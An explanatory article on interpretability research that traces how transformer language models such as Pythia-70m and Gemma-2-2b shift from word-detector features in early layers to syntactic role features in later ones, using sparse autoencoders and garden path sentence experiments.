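# From word detectors to syntactic features across the layers of transformer language models

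## What do layers, features and grammatical roles mean here?

A transformer language model predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. It passes the text through a stack of layers that share one design but have different learned weights. To find out what the layers do, researchers look for features, which are internal signals that respond to a recognisable property of the text. In the first layers, most of the features they have found respond to one particular word, whatever its grammatical role. In later layers, many features respond to a grammatical role or boundary, such as a subject, an object or the end of a clause, across many different words.

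In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, Hanna and Mueller (2024) found this pattern in Pythia-70m, an open model with six layers. One feature, at layer 0, responds only to the word "the". Another, at layer 4, responds to many different words, but only where a subordinate clause could end.

### What a layer can do

The model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Pythia's vocabulary has 50,304 tokens. Common words have their own token, and rarer ones are split into parts. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) explain in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* that words are split without regard to linguistic units such as plural endings. A token also usually includes the space before the word, so "Bill" at the start of a text and "bill" in the middle of one are different tokens.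 A detector for a token can therefore be narrower than a detector for a word.

For each token the model fetches a vector from a table, the token's embedding, which in Pythia-70m is 512 numbers long. That vector begins the residual stream for its position. Every layer then computes two more vectors and adds them on:

x_i(ℓ) = x_i(ℓ − 1) + a_i(ℓ) + m_i(ℓ)

Here x_i(ℓ) is the stream at position i after layer ℓ, a_i(ℓ) is the contribution of the layer's attention, and m_i(ℓ) is the contribution of its multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Layer numbers start at 0, so x_i(−1) is the embedding.

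Attention moves information between positions, and nothing else in the model does. Each attention part contains several heads. To update position i, a head computes a query vector from the stream at i, and a key vector and a value vector from the stream at every position j up to and including i. The dot product of the query with a key gives a score. In the formulation that Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, use, the head divides the scores by the square root of its own width and turns them into weights α_ij that add up to 1. It then sums the values v_j by weight:

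head_i = Σ_{j ≤ i} α_ij v_j

Another matrix converts this sum into a vector that can be added to the stream. Because j ≤ i, information travels only from left to right.

The MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector there by a matrix to get a wider vector, applies a non-linear function g to each number, and multiplies the result back down to the original width: MLP(x) = g(x W_in) W_out. This lets it combine information already at that position. For example, if a head has copied information about a preceding verb to a noun's position, an MLP there could turn "noun" plus "verb just before" into a signal for "object".

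Part of the pattern follows from this design alone. The embedding of "bill" is the same in every sentence, so it can carry general facts about "bill", including how often it is a subject, but nothing about the current sentence. Information about the word's role in that sentence has to come in through attention. Attention starts at layer 0, where a head could already bring the verb's embedding to the noun. The design therefore allows, but does not require, role features to appear mainly at layers 3 and 4 of a six-layer model, with word detectors concentrated in the layers below.

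Each layer adds to the stream, so the word's embedding stays in the sum at every depth unless a later layer writes a vector that cancels it. This makes "a feature at layer 4" ambiguous. The features in Hanna and Mueller's study come from the stream, so one found at layer 4 may have been present since layer 2. Solinsky and Pakhomov analyse only what each attention part and each MLP adds, because the stream mixes together everything written earlier. Layer 3 is halfway up a six-layer model but only a tenth of the way up a thirty-layer one, so comparisons between models of different sizes use relative depth.

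Transformers usually have one residual stream per token, but some newer models differ. Hyper-connections replace the single stream with several parallel ones, which learned weights mix. Most versions use four streams, according to *xHC* (2026). *GHC* (2026) mentions several recent large models that use a simplified form. Most interpretability methods assume a single stream, as *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) points out, so findings from Pythia do not carry over to these models without further work.

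### From neurons to features

The neuron, a single number in the MLP's wide middle vector, is a natural unit to examine. Researchers usually do this by collecting the texts on which a neuron is most active, but these texts often have nothing in common. Hanna and Mueller cite a neuron that responds to sentences about historical dates, objects in containers and the meanings of songs. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

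One cause is that a network doesn't have to store each concept in a single number. Solinsky and Pakhomov describe a three-number system that stores "noun" as (1, 0, 0), "singular" as (0, 1, 0) and "animal" as (0, 0, 1). The same system could store them as (0.5, −3, 2), (1.5, 7, 4) and (6, −2.5, 1) and produce identical output, provided the surrounding matrices were adjusted to match. The non-linear function in the MLP makes neurons somewhat more likely to have separate meanings, but not enough to give every neuron a single meaning.

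The other cause is crowding. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, work from the hypothesis that concepts are directions in the space of activations, and that networks fit in more concepts than they have dimensions by using directions that are almost perpendicular. They call this superposition. As a toy example with invented numbers, suppose a stream two numbers wide holds three features whose directions are 120 degrees apart: A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87). The first number goes up with A and down with either B or C, so on its own it is a polysemantic unit. If only A is active, at strength 2, the stream is (2, 0). Its dot products with the three directions are 2, −1 and −1, and setting the negative ones to zero recovers A at its correct strength. Recovery is less accurate when several features are active together. If A and B are each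 active at strength 1, the stream is (0.5, 0.87), and the same procedure identifies both features but at half their strength.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does this kind of arithmetic with thousands of directions, which it learns from the model's activations. In the form that Hanna and Mueller use, it computes

f = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

where

- x is an activation vector from the model, at one position and one place in the stack, with d numbers (512 in Pythia-70m);
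- b_d is the decoder bias, a learned vector of d numbers that serves as the baseline from which the features describe departures;
- W_e is the encoder matrix, with one row of d weights for each feature;
- b_e is the encoder bias, one number per feature, which can hold a feature at zero until the match is strong enough;
- ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others alone;
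- f is the list of feature activations, 32,768 of them in the SAEs that Hanna and Mueller applied to Pythia, or 64 for each number in x;
- W_d is the decoder matrix, whose column i is the direction that feature i contributes;
- x̂ is the reconstruction of x.

Training pushes x̂ towards x while keeping most of f at zero. Templeton and colleagues minimise ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i ‖W_d,i‖, where W_d,i is column i of the decoder and λ sets how strongly active features are penalised. Solinsky and Pakhomov enforce sparsity more directly by keeping the k largest activations and setting the rest to zero.

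SAEs never reconstruct activations completely. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The part that the SAE misses could contain grammatical information. The training also uses no grammatical labels. Someone reads the texts on which a feature is most active and labels it "subjects" or "the word *the*". That label is a guess that still needs to be tested.

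### What "After the politician signed the bill" leaves open

"After the politician signed the bill", a fragment from Hanna and Mueller's study, contains most of the grammar that matters here. "Politician" is the subject of "signed". It names who did the signing, and in the present tense it would determine whether the verb is "signs" or "sign". "Bill", on the reading most people reach first, is the object, the thing signed. A verb with its subject, its object and their modifiers makes a clause. This one is a subordinate clause because it cannot stand alone as a sentence and depends on a main clause that has not yet appeared. The clause boundary is where the clause ends.

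Universal Dependencies, a project that annotates the grammar of many languages in one scheme, labels a clause of this sort an adverbial clause and the word "after" its marker. But even the function of "after" depends on the sentence. In the project's guidelines, it introduces a subordinate clause in "Sue left after we did" but is a plain preposition in "Sue left after the rehearsal", which has no subordinate clause.

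The fragment "After the politician signed the bill" can continue in two ways. In "After the politician signed the bill, the reporters went home", "bill" is the object of "signed" and ends the subordinate clause. In "After the politician signed the bill was sent to the archive", the clause ends at "signed", which has no object, and "bill" is the subject of "was sent". Most writers would put a comma after "signed" there. Without the comma, it is a garden path sentence, whose beginning suggests a structure that the rest of the sentence rules out.

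At the word "bill", the role is therefore still undetermined, and in a left-to-right model the vector at that position will never contain the answer, because attention at every layer draws only on positions j ≤ i. Any information about the role in the stream at "bill" is a prediction based on "After the politician signed the bill". The stream may favour one reading or represent both at different strengths. The model can register which prediction was correct only in the separate stream at "was" or in those further right.

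In a model like Pythia, which sees only the text so far, a "subject detector" detects tokens that could be subjects given that text. Similarly, the layer-4 feature for ends of subordinate clauses is active where a clause could stop, whether or not it does. "The bill" at the start of a sentence is very probably a subject, unless the next word is "collector". BERT, a 2018 model that fills in missing words, uses the text on both sides, so its vector for "bill" can reflect the word's role in the whole sentence. Measurements of subjecthood in BERT and Pythia therefore measure partly different things.

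### Keep the word, change the role

A token detector responds to one token in any grammatical role, while a syntactic feature detector responds to a role or boundary regardless of the token. The two can be hard to tell apart in ordinary text because some words appear mostly in one role. Testing the same word in different roles, and then different words in the same role, separates them.

This table shows invented activations for two features at the position of "bill" or "letter" in four sentences: "The bill angered the senator", "The senator read the bill", "The letter angered the senator" and "The senator read the letter".

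| Word | "bill" detector, word as subject | "bill" detector, word as object | Subject detector, word as subject | Subject detector, word as object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bill | 3.1 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 0.0 |
| letter | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 0.1 |

For the "bill" detector, changing the role moves the activation by 0.1, while changing the word takes it from about 3 to zero. For the subject detector, changing the word lowers the activation by 0.2, while changing the role lowers it by more than 2. Real features will be less clear-cut, and two nouns are too few, but the comparison is the same with two hundred nouns.

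Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald (2022), in *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order*, built such a test set by swapping subjects and objects in real sentences, so that "The chef chopped the onion" becomes "The onion chopped the chef". Chefs usually do the chopping, so a feature that responded to nouns for people would look like a subject detector on most text. In the swapped sentence, it would stay active on "chef", which is now the object. Using probes, classifiers trained to predict a property from the activations, they found that the early layers of BERT and GPT-2 largely reflected the word and that the role could be read from later layers.

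Their experiments also address a weakness in the table. English subjects come early, so the invented subject detector might just detect nouns near the start of a sentence. Papadimitriou and colleagues scrambled sentences so that no word moved more than two places, which keeps rough position but ruins the syntax. Probes trained and tested on the scrambled text performed at about chance on nouns in untypical roles. Rough position was therefore not enough for the probes, but each SAE feature would need its own check, for instance with "Yesterday in the capital the bill angered the senator".

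A feature can also be neither kind. It might respond to "bill" as a subject but not in the other three cells. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, treat words as fillers and syntactic positions as roles, and built SAEs with one feature for each pairing, such as "actor" as subject. On sentences from a single template, these hand-built SAEs accounted for about 96% of the variance on average across six models. But the vectors came from the end of the sentence or from a summary of the whole sentence, so we can infer little from them about the noun's own position. Zhang and McCoy think it is unworkable to have a separate concept for every pairing of word and role in language generally, because there would be far too many. Pair features are still plausible for common words, and a study that sorts every feature into "word" or "syntax" has no category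 for them.

### Word-level and sentence-level grammar

"Bill" is a singular noun on both readings of the fragment, and only its grammatical role changes. The annotation scheme in *Universal Dependencies v2* (Nivre, de Marneffe and colleagues, 2020) has separate layers for these two kinds of information. The morphological layer has 17 part-of-speech tags, along with features such as number and tense, for describing individual words. The syntactic layer has 37 relations, such as subject and object, for describing how words relate to each other.

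Much of the disagreement over where syntax sits in a language model comes from confusing grammatical categories, such as part of speech and number, with grammatical roles, such as subject and object. The categories are part of grammar, but a model can often get them from the token alone. Someone who reports early syntax after finding nouns and verbs separated at layer 0 and someone who reports late syntax after finding subjects at layer 4 may therefore both be right. Hanna and Mueller find some features for nouns and past-tense verbs among the word detectors in the lower layers, which is consistent with the claim that word detectors come before syntactic features. A counterexample would be a feature at layer 0 or 1 that was active on many nouns when they were subjects and inactive when the same nouns were objects.

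Word-level properties and grammatical roles are not always easy to separate. Word-level properties sometimes depend on context. Solinsky and Pakhomov expect "man" to carry a "singular noun" signal straight from its embedding, whereas "deer" has to get its number from a word like "one" in "one deer". A word's form can also indicate its role. "Him" is hardly ever the subject of a finite verb, so a token detector for "him" is close to being an object detector. This overlap is widespread in languages with case endings. In the Russian for "I wrote the letter with a quill", an example from the Universal Dependencies guidelines, the ending on the word for "quill" expresses what English expresses with "with". An ordering from word detectors to syntactic features that is clear in English, where nouns have the same form as subjects and objects, might well be less clear in Russian.

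### Observing and intervening

Knowing what a feature responds to does not tell us whether the model uses it, so Templeton and colleagues check two things about a proposed label. The first is specificity, whether the property is really there when the feature is active. The second is influence on behaviour, whether changing the feature changes the output as the label predicts.

Researchers can check specificity by observation, which means running text through the model and recording activations. The two-by-two test and probing are both forms of observation. Templeton and colleagues report more difficulty with sensitivity, the share of all suitable text on which a feature becomes active. For example, a feature can respond only to subjects and still miss most of them.

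To test a feature's influence, researchers change the activation partway through a run and let the later layers continue from the changed value. For the fragment, a convenient measure is m = p(",") − p("was"), where p is the probability of each as the next token. It is high when the model favours "bill" as an object. A feature's indirect effect is the change in m when the experimenter sets that feature to zero and lets everything else run as usual. If the model relies on a subject detector, forcing it on at "bill" should lower m, and forcing on an object detector should raise it.

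Interventions can also mislead. Ferrando and colleagues warn that zeroing an activation or adding noise to it can take the network outside its normal range, and that later components sometimes compensate for the damage, which hides how important the removed part was. Hanna and Mueller defend zeroing SAE features. They argue that a feature is nonzero only when it moves parts of x away from their mean value, so setting it to zero removes only that shift.

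The words a feature activates on don't always show what it does in the model. Solinsky and Pakhomov found that some features that activate on plural nouns in Pythia-70m, and so look grammatical, have no effect on the verb when altered. Conversely, Hanna and Mueller found that detectors for words like "the", which should be neutral between the two readings, shifted the model's preference toward one of them.

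## Which features does a model use at each layer when a sentence can be read two ways?

Garden path sentences come from psycholinguistics, the study of how people process language. Readers slow down at the word that rules out the structure they had started on, and psycholinguists use the size of the delay to test theories of reading. These theories differ over whether readers pursue one structure at a time or several in parallel, and whether they repair a structure when it is ruled out or analyse the words afresh.

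Researchers can also use these sentences to test language models. The next-word prediction after "After the politician signed the bill" indicates which role the model favours for "bill". Researchers can search every layer for the features that push the prediction towards either role, then examine what those features respond to. Hanna and Mueller did this in Pythia-70m and in Gemma-2-2b, a larger open model from Google with 26 layers. Their results are the most direct evidence that word detectors give way to syntactic features in deeper layers.

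### The sentences and the measure

Hanna and Mueller adapted 72 English sentences from an existing set, 24 for each of three structures. Psycholinguists name each structure after its two readings, starting with the garden path reading, which is the one the sentence's opening suggests.

- In NP/Z sentences, a verb like "signed" takes either a noun phrase as its object or nothing at all ("zero").
- In NP/S sentences, a verb like "knew" takes either a noun phrase or a whole clause. "The guitarist knew the song" can stop there, or it can continue "was too long", which makes "the song" the subject of a new clause. Linguists call that clause a sentential complement.
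- In MV/RR sentences, a verb like "brought" is either the main verb or the start of a reduced relative clause, as in "the woman (who was) brought the mail".

They also changed the verb in each ambiguous fragment to make two versions that each allow only one reading. For instance, "rejected" needs an object, and "arrived" cannot have one.

| Structure | Ambiguous fragment | Verb for the garden path reading only | Verb for the other reading only | Next tokens compared |
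|---|---|---|---|---|
| NP/Z | After the politician signed the bill | rejected | arrived | comma, "was" |
| NP/S | The guitarist knew the song | wrote | said | full stop, "was" |
| MV/RR | The woman brought the mail | moved | shown | full stop, "was" |

The measure m, introduced earlier for the "signed" fragment, becomes p(GP) − p(non-GP) for all three structures. Here p(GP) is the probability of the punctuation mark, and p(non-GP) is the probability of "was".

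Pythia's predictions shifted in the right direction when the verb changed. On the ambiguous fragments it favoured the comma after "signed the bill" but "was" after "knew the song", which agrees with evidence that people find the unexpected reading easier in NP/S sentences than in NP/Z ones. But the "arrived" fragments only lowered m to about zero. Hanna and Mueller partly attribute this to punctuation, since writers normally put a comma after "arrived" there, and the models do favour "was" when the comma is included.

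Two tokens represent two readings only crudely, since other tokens, such as "is", "could" and "should", also fit the second reading of the "signed" fragment. Hanna and Mueller kept the two-token version because larger sets gave the same results in early trials. It didn't work for MV/RR. After "The woman shown the mail", Pythia gave both the full stop and "was" a low probability, and its most probable token was "to", which doesn't settle the reading. They dropped this structure from the main analyses, leaving 48 ambiguous fragments.

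### Scoring a feature without removing it

The features came from SAEs that Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) had trained for *Sparse Feature Circuits*, the paper that introduced the method. They trained one SAE on Pythia's embeddings and three for each layer, one each on the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. The 19 SAEs have 32,768 features each, more than 620,000 in total, and each feature can matter at any position in the fragment. Zeroing them one at a time would take a separate run for every feature at every position.

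Attribution patching replaces those runs with an estimate based on the slope of m with respect to each feature's activation. If a small increase in a feature's activation raises m, then removing the feature should lower m by roughly the slope times the activation. A single backward pass through the network, the same calculation used in training, gives the slopes for all the features at once. But the slope at a feature's current activation can be misleading. For example, once a feature is strong enough to have had its full effect, changing its activation slightly has no effect on m, even though removing the feature would change m a lot.

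Integrated gradients deal with this by measuring the slope at several points between zero and the current activation. The procedure has four steps.

1. Run the fragment and record each feature's activation a. Write each activation vector as the sum of its SAE features plus whatever the SAE missed, which leaves the output unchanged but makes it a function of the features.
2. Scale the activation down to a fraction k/K of a, let the later layers run from there, and compute the slope of m. Features that do not feed into one another can share these runs.
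3. Repeat for K = 10 fractions, from 0 to 9/10, and average the slopes.
4. Multiply the average by the change that zeroing would make, which is 0 − a.

As a formula, the estimated indirect effect is

ÎE = −a · (1/K) Σ_{k=0}^{K−1} ∂m/∂a, with each slope taken at activation (k/K)·a.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an object detector has activation 2 and that m depends on its activation as m(a) = 0.05 + 0.2a − 0.05a². The true effect of removing it is m(0) − m(2) = 0.05 − 0.25 = −0.20. The slope is 0.2 − 0.1a, which is zero at a = 2, so plain attribution patching gives the feature a score of 0. At ten evenly spaced activations from 0 to 1.8, the slope falls from 0.20 to 0.02 and averages 0.11. Multiplying this average by −2, the change in activation, gives −0.22, which is close to the true effect.

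Because of the minus sign, a negative score means that removing the feature lowers m, so the feature had been supporting the garden path reading. A positive score means that it had been supporting the other reading. Object detectors should score below zero and subject detectors above it. Marks and colleagues define the effect this way, and the scores Hanna and Mueller report follow the same convention. However, the formula printed in Hanna and Mueller's paper has no minus sign and, taken literally, would reverse the sign of every score. It also adds up eleven slopes and divides by ten, so the version above uses the ten fractions from Marks and colleagues instead.

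Marks and colleagues compared estimated and exact effects on 30 sentences from a subject–verb agreement task. Plain attribution patching was mostly accurate but underestimated the effects of the layer-0 MLP and the early residual stream. Integrated gradients takes more compute but improved these estimates considerably. Hanna and Mueller found most of their word detectors in the early residual stream, so plain attribution patching could have made the first layers look less important than they are.

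In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) separately tested SAEs from the same release by zeroing single features at layer 3 and using slopes alone to predict how the features at layer 4 would change. The median error was 7.5% of the size of the true change. For SAEs that keep only the k largest activations, the error was 74% to 80%, because a small change can swap one feature for another. Slope-based scores are therefore more reliable for the SAEs in this experiment than for many newer ones, although Li's figures cover a single step between layers, not the whole path to the output.

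### From "the" to the end of a clause

Hanna and Mueller kept every feature whose score had an absolute value above 0.1, and every link between features with an effect above 0.001. The resulting circuits for Pythia have 65 features for NP/Z sentences and 155 for NP/S sentences.

They labelled all of these by hand, looking at the texts on which each feature was most active and the tokens whose probability changed most when they removed the feature. Automatic labelling would have been a poor option because language models tend to describe such features by topic or word meaning and overlook syntax. Volunteers who described features for Marks and colleagues made the same mistake, often writing something like "text about politics" and ignoring grammatical patterns such as plural nouns.

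The large majority of the features were word detectors in the embeddings or the first two layers. In the upper layers, many features respond to subjects, objects and the ends of clauses. Four residual-stream features illustrate the range. Each is named by its layer, followed by its number in that layer's SAE.

| Feature | Label | Text on which it is active | Reading it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0/8234 | the word "the" | "the University of Phoenix" | neither |
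| 3/835 | subjects of sentential clauses | "would determine if a complaint has merit" | "the song" as subject |
| 4/8505 | object nouns and nouns in prepositional phrases | "He left the hotel shortly after midnight" | "the bill" or "the song" as object |
| 4/14907 | ends of subordinate clauses | "When it released alongside Fire Emblem Fates in June of 2015" | depends on position |

Feature 4/14907 distinguishes the two NP/Z readings because it is active at "bill" for the garden path reading and at "signed" for the other. Its label may be a little too narrow, because another of its example texts begins "after years of watching youtube videos on that topic", which is a prepositional phrase, not a subordinate clause, under the Universal Dependencies guidelines. The feature might respond more generally to places where an opening phrase could end and a comma could follow. This would still be a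 sentence-level property and would still help predict the comma after "bill".

Feature 4/8505 is also broader than "object", since it covers nouns after prepositions. Hanna and Mueller note that this combination resembles the accusative case, which English keeps in "him" and "them" and uses after both verbs and prepositions. They take this as a hint that Pythia has learned a general grammatical category. But nouns after verbs and prepositions also rarely come first in a clause, so confirming this would require a test that separates grammatical role from position.

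The scores fit the labels, with negative scores for features of the garden path reading and positive scores for features of the other reading. The people who chose the labels had not seen a feature's sign in the text it responds to, so this agreement is some evidence that the labels are meaningful, though weaker evidence than a blind test would give.

Some features in the circuits combine information about words and syntax. For example, some of the NP/Z features fall into groups labelled "the" before objects, "the" before subjects and "the" in subordinate clauses. Each group is tied to one word in one grammatical setting, so it is narrower than a subject detector and more sensitive to context than feature 0/8234. The noun has not yet appeared at "the", so these features can only reflect a prediction about the role of the phrase that is starting.

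The results for Gemma-2-2b were similar. Hanna and Mueller used SAEs with 16,384 features each and raised the threshold to 0.12 to keep the number of features manageable, which left 182 for NP/Z and 179 for NP/S. The lower layers again contained mainly word-level features and features with no apparent relation to the syntax, while the upper layers contained more syntactic ones. They found word detectors in layers 0 to 2, about the first 12% of Gemma's depth, compared with layers 0 and 1 in Pythia, the first third of its depth.

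### Forcing the other reading

Hanna and Mueller tested the labels by changing groups of features and checking whether the prediction moved as expected from the labels. In the NP/Z sentences, they tried to induce the reading that Pythia disfavours, in which "bill" is a subject. They set the subject detectors to 2.0 and the object detectors to 0 at "bill". They also set the clause-end detectors to 2.0 at "signed" and to 0 at "bill", as if the clause had ended before "bill".

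In the NP/S sentences, Pythia already leans towards reading "the song" as a subject, so the researchers tried to shift it towards the object reading. They set the subject detectors to 0 and the object detectors to 2.0 at "song", and switched off the features for verbs that introduce a clause. As a control, they did the same to equal numbers of randomly chosen features.

Both interventions reversed Pythia's preference, and the random ones had almost no effect. Hanna and Mueller then repeated the experiment on a benchmark with 7,952 NP/Z and 7,948 NP/S sentences, of which their original set is a small part. These sentences vary in length and vocabulary, but the same features, chosen using 24 sentences per structure, reversed the preference again. The features are therefore unlikely to be peculiar to a few words in the original set.

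The result is strong evidence that the features can control the prediction, but weaker evidence about how much they normally influence it. On the ambiguous fragments, the average activation of the labelled features in layers 3 to 5 was between 0.27 and 0.41, so 2.0 is roughly five to seven times the usual level. The same treatment of the random features did not change the preference, so a large disturbance alone does not explain the reversal. But Hanna and Mueller had selected the labelled features because they affect m, so these features were likely to have a larger effect than random ones. The researchers also changed the subject, object and clause detectors together, so we can't tell from the reversal which group contributed most.

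Activations in Gemma are generally much larger, so Hanna and Mueller used 100 instead of 2.0. The NP/Z intervention made "was" more probable than the comma. The NP/S result is harder to interpret. The probability of the full stop rose from 0.000005 to 0.004, while that of "was" fell to about one in a billion. This reversed the preference between the two, but together they now account for less than half a percent of the probability, and other continuations have probably overtaken both. If the intervention had cleanly produced the object reading, the full stop should have become much more likely than that.

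### Both readings at once

Hanna and Mueller found that both object and subject features were active in Pythia at "bill" in "After the politician signed the bill". If Pythia represented only the more likely reading, in which "the bill" is the object, the subject features should have been inactive. More than half of the labelled features for each reading were active, in both NP/Z and NP/S sentences. SAE features are inactive on most text, so this much activity is unlikely to be background noise.

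They looked for the same thing with probes trained on the Penn Treebank, English text with hand-annotated parses. Each probe takes the residual stream vectors of two words at one layer and estimates whether one depends on the other. For "signed" and "bill", a dependency means that "bill" is the object of "signed". The probes favoured a dependency in NP/Z sentences and no dependency in NP/S sentences, in line with the model's own predictions. They also gave some probability to the alternative at every layer, though the last layer is a partial exception because the probes worked poorly there.

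Some of that second reading may come from the probes themselves. On the unambiguous fragments, they still gave the ungrammatical reading a probability above zero in most cases, and they performed particularly poorly on the "arrived" type. The probes and the circuits do use some of the same features. Hanna and Mueller scored features by their effect on the probe's output and compared the highest-scoring ones with the circuit's features in the same layer. The highest-scoring features included 60% to 80% of the circuit's features in the embeddings and 35% to 45% in layers 3 and 4, compared with almost none expected by chance.

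A subject detector and an object detector can also both be active on the same noun without the model representing the two as alternatives. Hanna and Mueller make this distinction. Their experiment shows that signals for both readings are present, but not that any part of the model represents the sentence as ambiguous.

Language models find the disambiguating word in a garden path sentence surprising, but far less so than human reading times would suggest. Keeping several readings available explains at most a small part of this difference, at least in models that build explicit parse trees as they go. *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (2026) describes a test in which researchers limited how many parses such models could keep at once. Fewer parses led to larger predicted effects, but even the largest were orders of magnitude below the human ones, even when the researchers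 removed every parse that fitted the correct reading.

### After the ambiguity is resolved

People often keep their first reading of a sentence even after the rest of the sentence rules it out. After reading "The boy fed the chicken smiled", where "fed the chicken" means that the boy was given chicken, many will answer yes to "Did the boy feed the chicken?" Hanna and Mueller asked both models two questions like this about each sentence, one whose correct answer is "yes" and one whose correct answer is "no".

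Pythia mostly gave the same answer whatever the question and scored exactly 50%. Gemma answered 83.3% of the NP/S questions and 70.9% of the NP/Z questions correctly, so the rest of the analysis uses Gemma alone.

They defined two possible strategies by the features the model would use. In repair, the model would return to the subject and object detectors it had computed before the disambiguating word and select among them. In reanalysis, it would use only earlier features that favor neither reading, such as word and part-of-speech detectors, and perhaps compute new syntactic features later.

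To tell these apart, they built a second set of circuits for the question-answering task, with m = p("Yes") − p("No"). They measured its overlap with the first set as the number of features in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. The overlap was 0% for NP/S and 0.2% for NP/Z. The most influential features for the answers had little to do with either parse. For example, some of those that promoted "Yes" were active on expressions of agreement such as "Certainly" and "Of course". Gemma therefore did not appear to repair its earlier analysis, but the new features were not the syntactic ones that reanalysis in the human sense would require.

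Removing features from the first set of circuits also made little difference. Removing the ten strongest NP/Z features for either reading changed the NP/Z score by at most one answer, or about two percentage points, since there were 48 questions per structure. The largest shifts came from features that Hanna and Mueller had found with the MV/RR sentences. Removing those that support the garden path reading raised the NP/Z score from 70.9% to 79.2%, and removing those that oppose it lowered the score to 60.4%. Both changes are in the direction one would expect if the answers depended on the parse, although each involves only four or five questions. The features can fairly be described as "barely reused", but not as unused.

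Later work shows that the abandoned reading does affect how a model processes the text that follows. *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (Ding, 2026) put garden path sentences such as "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods" before new fragments such as "While the nurse washed the baby", then measured how strongly a model favoured "the baby" as the object of "washed". To separate the effect of the abandoned reading from the effects of a missing comma or a particular verb, Ding subtracted the results for matched sentences with the comma or with a verb like "slept".

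In all 22 models in this experiment, the garden path sentence made the object reading of the new fragment more likely. On average it about doubled the odds, roughly three-quarters of the effect of a sentence in which "the deer" really is the object. Most of the effect remained when Ding's comparison used "they", which can't be an object, instead of a comma, so a learned habit of omitting commas does not account for it.

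Ding then swapped the internal states at "the deer" for states from a different sentence. In the models with 32 billion and 70 billion parameters, this removed almost all of the effect. Processing "ran" cannot change the states at "the deer", so they still carry the object analysis after the sentence has ruled it out. Attention can retrieve that analysis when the model processes new text.

This result is compatible with the small overlap in Gemma. A model may use a noun's stored role for a new clause without using it much for a yes-or-no question, because the two are different tasks. Ding replaced whole states, so the result does not identify the features involved, but it does show that role information computed at the noun can influence later predictions in models far larger than Pythia.

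### How much the labelled features account for

To check whether a circuit captures the model's behaviour, Hanna and Mueller calculated its faithfulness:

F = mean over sentences of [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

Here m is a difference in logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. Its value is m(M) for the full model, m(C) with every feature outside the circuit set to zero, and m(∅) with all features set to zero. A circuit that behaves just like the full model has a faithfulness of 1, and one that does no better than having no features has a faithfulness of 0.

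| Model | Structure | Features in circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | NP/Z | 65 | 3.48 |
| Pythia-70m | NP/S | 155 | 0.20 |
| Gemma-2-2b | NP/Z | 182 | 0.23 |
| Gemma-2-2b | NP/S | 179 | 0.07 |

Three of the circuits reproduce less than a quarter of the behaviour, which is not unusual for circuits small enough to label by hand. Marks and colleagues report that their 86-node circuit for subject–verb agreement reproduces 21% of the behaviour.

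A value of 3.48 can arise when features pull in opposite directions and the circuit includes too few on one side. It does not mean that the circuit is better than the model. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Pythia's features together move m by −5 towards "was" and by +4 towards the comma, for a net change of −1. If a circuit keeps −4.5 of the first and only +1 of the second, its net change is −3.5 and its faithfulness is 3.5. Hanna and Mueller offer this kind of explanation and suspect that the missing features support the garden path reading. The formula may also contribute to the high value, because it averages a ratio over sentences. A sentence on which the full model differs little from the empty one has a denominator close to zero and can dominate the average.

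These figures also make the circuits look better than they would if every feature had to pass the threshold, because Hanna and Mueller automatically included all the features in Pythia's embeddings and layer 0, and in Gemma's layers 0 to 2. Otherwise the circuit would have lacked information about many of the words in the sentence. A detector for "bill", for example, matters in only one of the 24 sentences, so averaging over all of them makes its effect look small. To pass a threshold of 0.1, it would need an effect of 2.4 in that one sentence.

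The count of word detectors in the early layers is therefore too low, but this alone doesn't weaken the claim that they are concentrated there. However, the same averaging would hide a feature for one particular noun at layer 4, and features in the later layers are not automatically included to compensate. The circuits are therefore better evidence that syntactic features are rare in the first layers than that word detectors are rare in the later ones. It is also unclear how far the pattern extends beyond these sentences, because the features were selected by their effect on a single task.

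Getting close to a faithfulness of 1 takes many hundreds of features in Pythia and more than a thousand in Gemma, too many to label by hand. Some features that passed the threshold were also hard to interpret. A few were active on nearly all text, and others seemingly at random. Hanna and Mueller left these out of their analysis because the features' effects had no consistent direction. The order from words to syntax was observed only among the strongest features that a person could name, and nobody knows whether the rest follow it.

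The SAEs also miss some of the variance in the residual stream, which Marks and colleagues report as 4% at layer 3 and 12% at layer 4. Li measured 17% and 22% on SAEs from the same release, using positions from sequences of 2,048 tokens, whereas the SAEs were trained on the first 128 tokens of each document. The difference in length may explain the gap. The garden path fragments are short, so the lower figures are probably more accurate for them.

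*Priors in Time* (2025) reports a different kind of instability. It covers 50 garden path sentences, such as "The old man the boat", and controls such as "The sailors man the boat", and compares the lists of SAE features active on different words within each sentence. The similarity between these lists varied sharply, even where the grammar gave reason to expect it to be stable. This is a reason to be cautious about inferring a sentence's structure from overall patterns of SAE activity. It is a weaker reason to doubt the circuits, because the evidence for them comes from individual features and from how the output changes when someone alters those features.

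It is unclear why detectors for neutral words like "the" are influential, and many other influential features are active before the fragment contains any evidence for either reading. Hanna and Mueller conclude that the models rely on spurious features alongside syntactic ones. But the detector for "the" may instead supply information that later layers need to recognise "the bill" as a noun phrase. Removing that information could change the probabilities of the comma and "was" by different amounts. Replacing "the" with "this" or "that" in the text would help to separate the two explanations. If m hardly changed, the detector would look more like a necessary input to the parse than a bias towards one reading.

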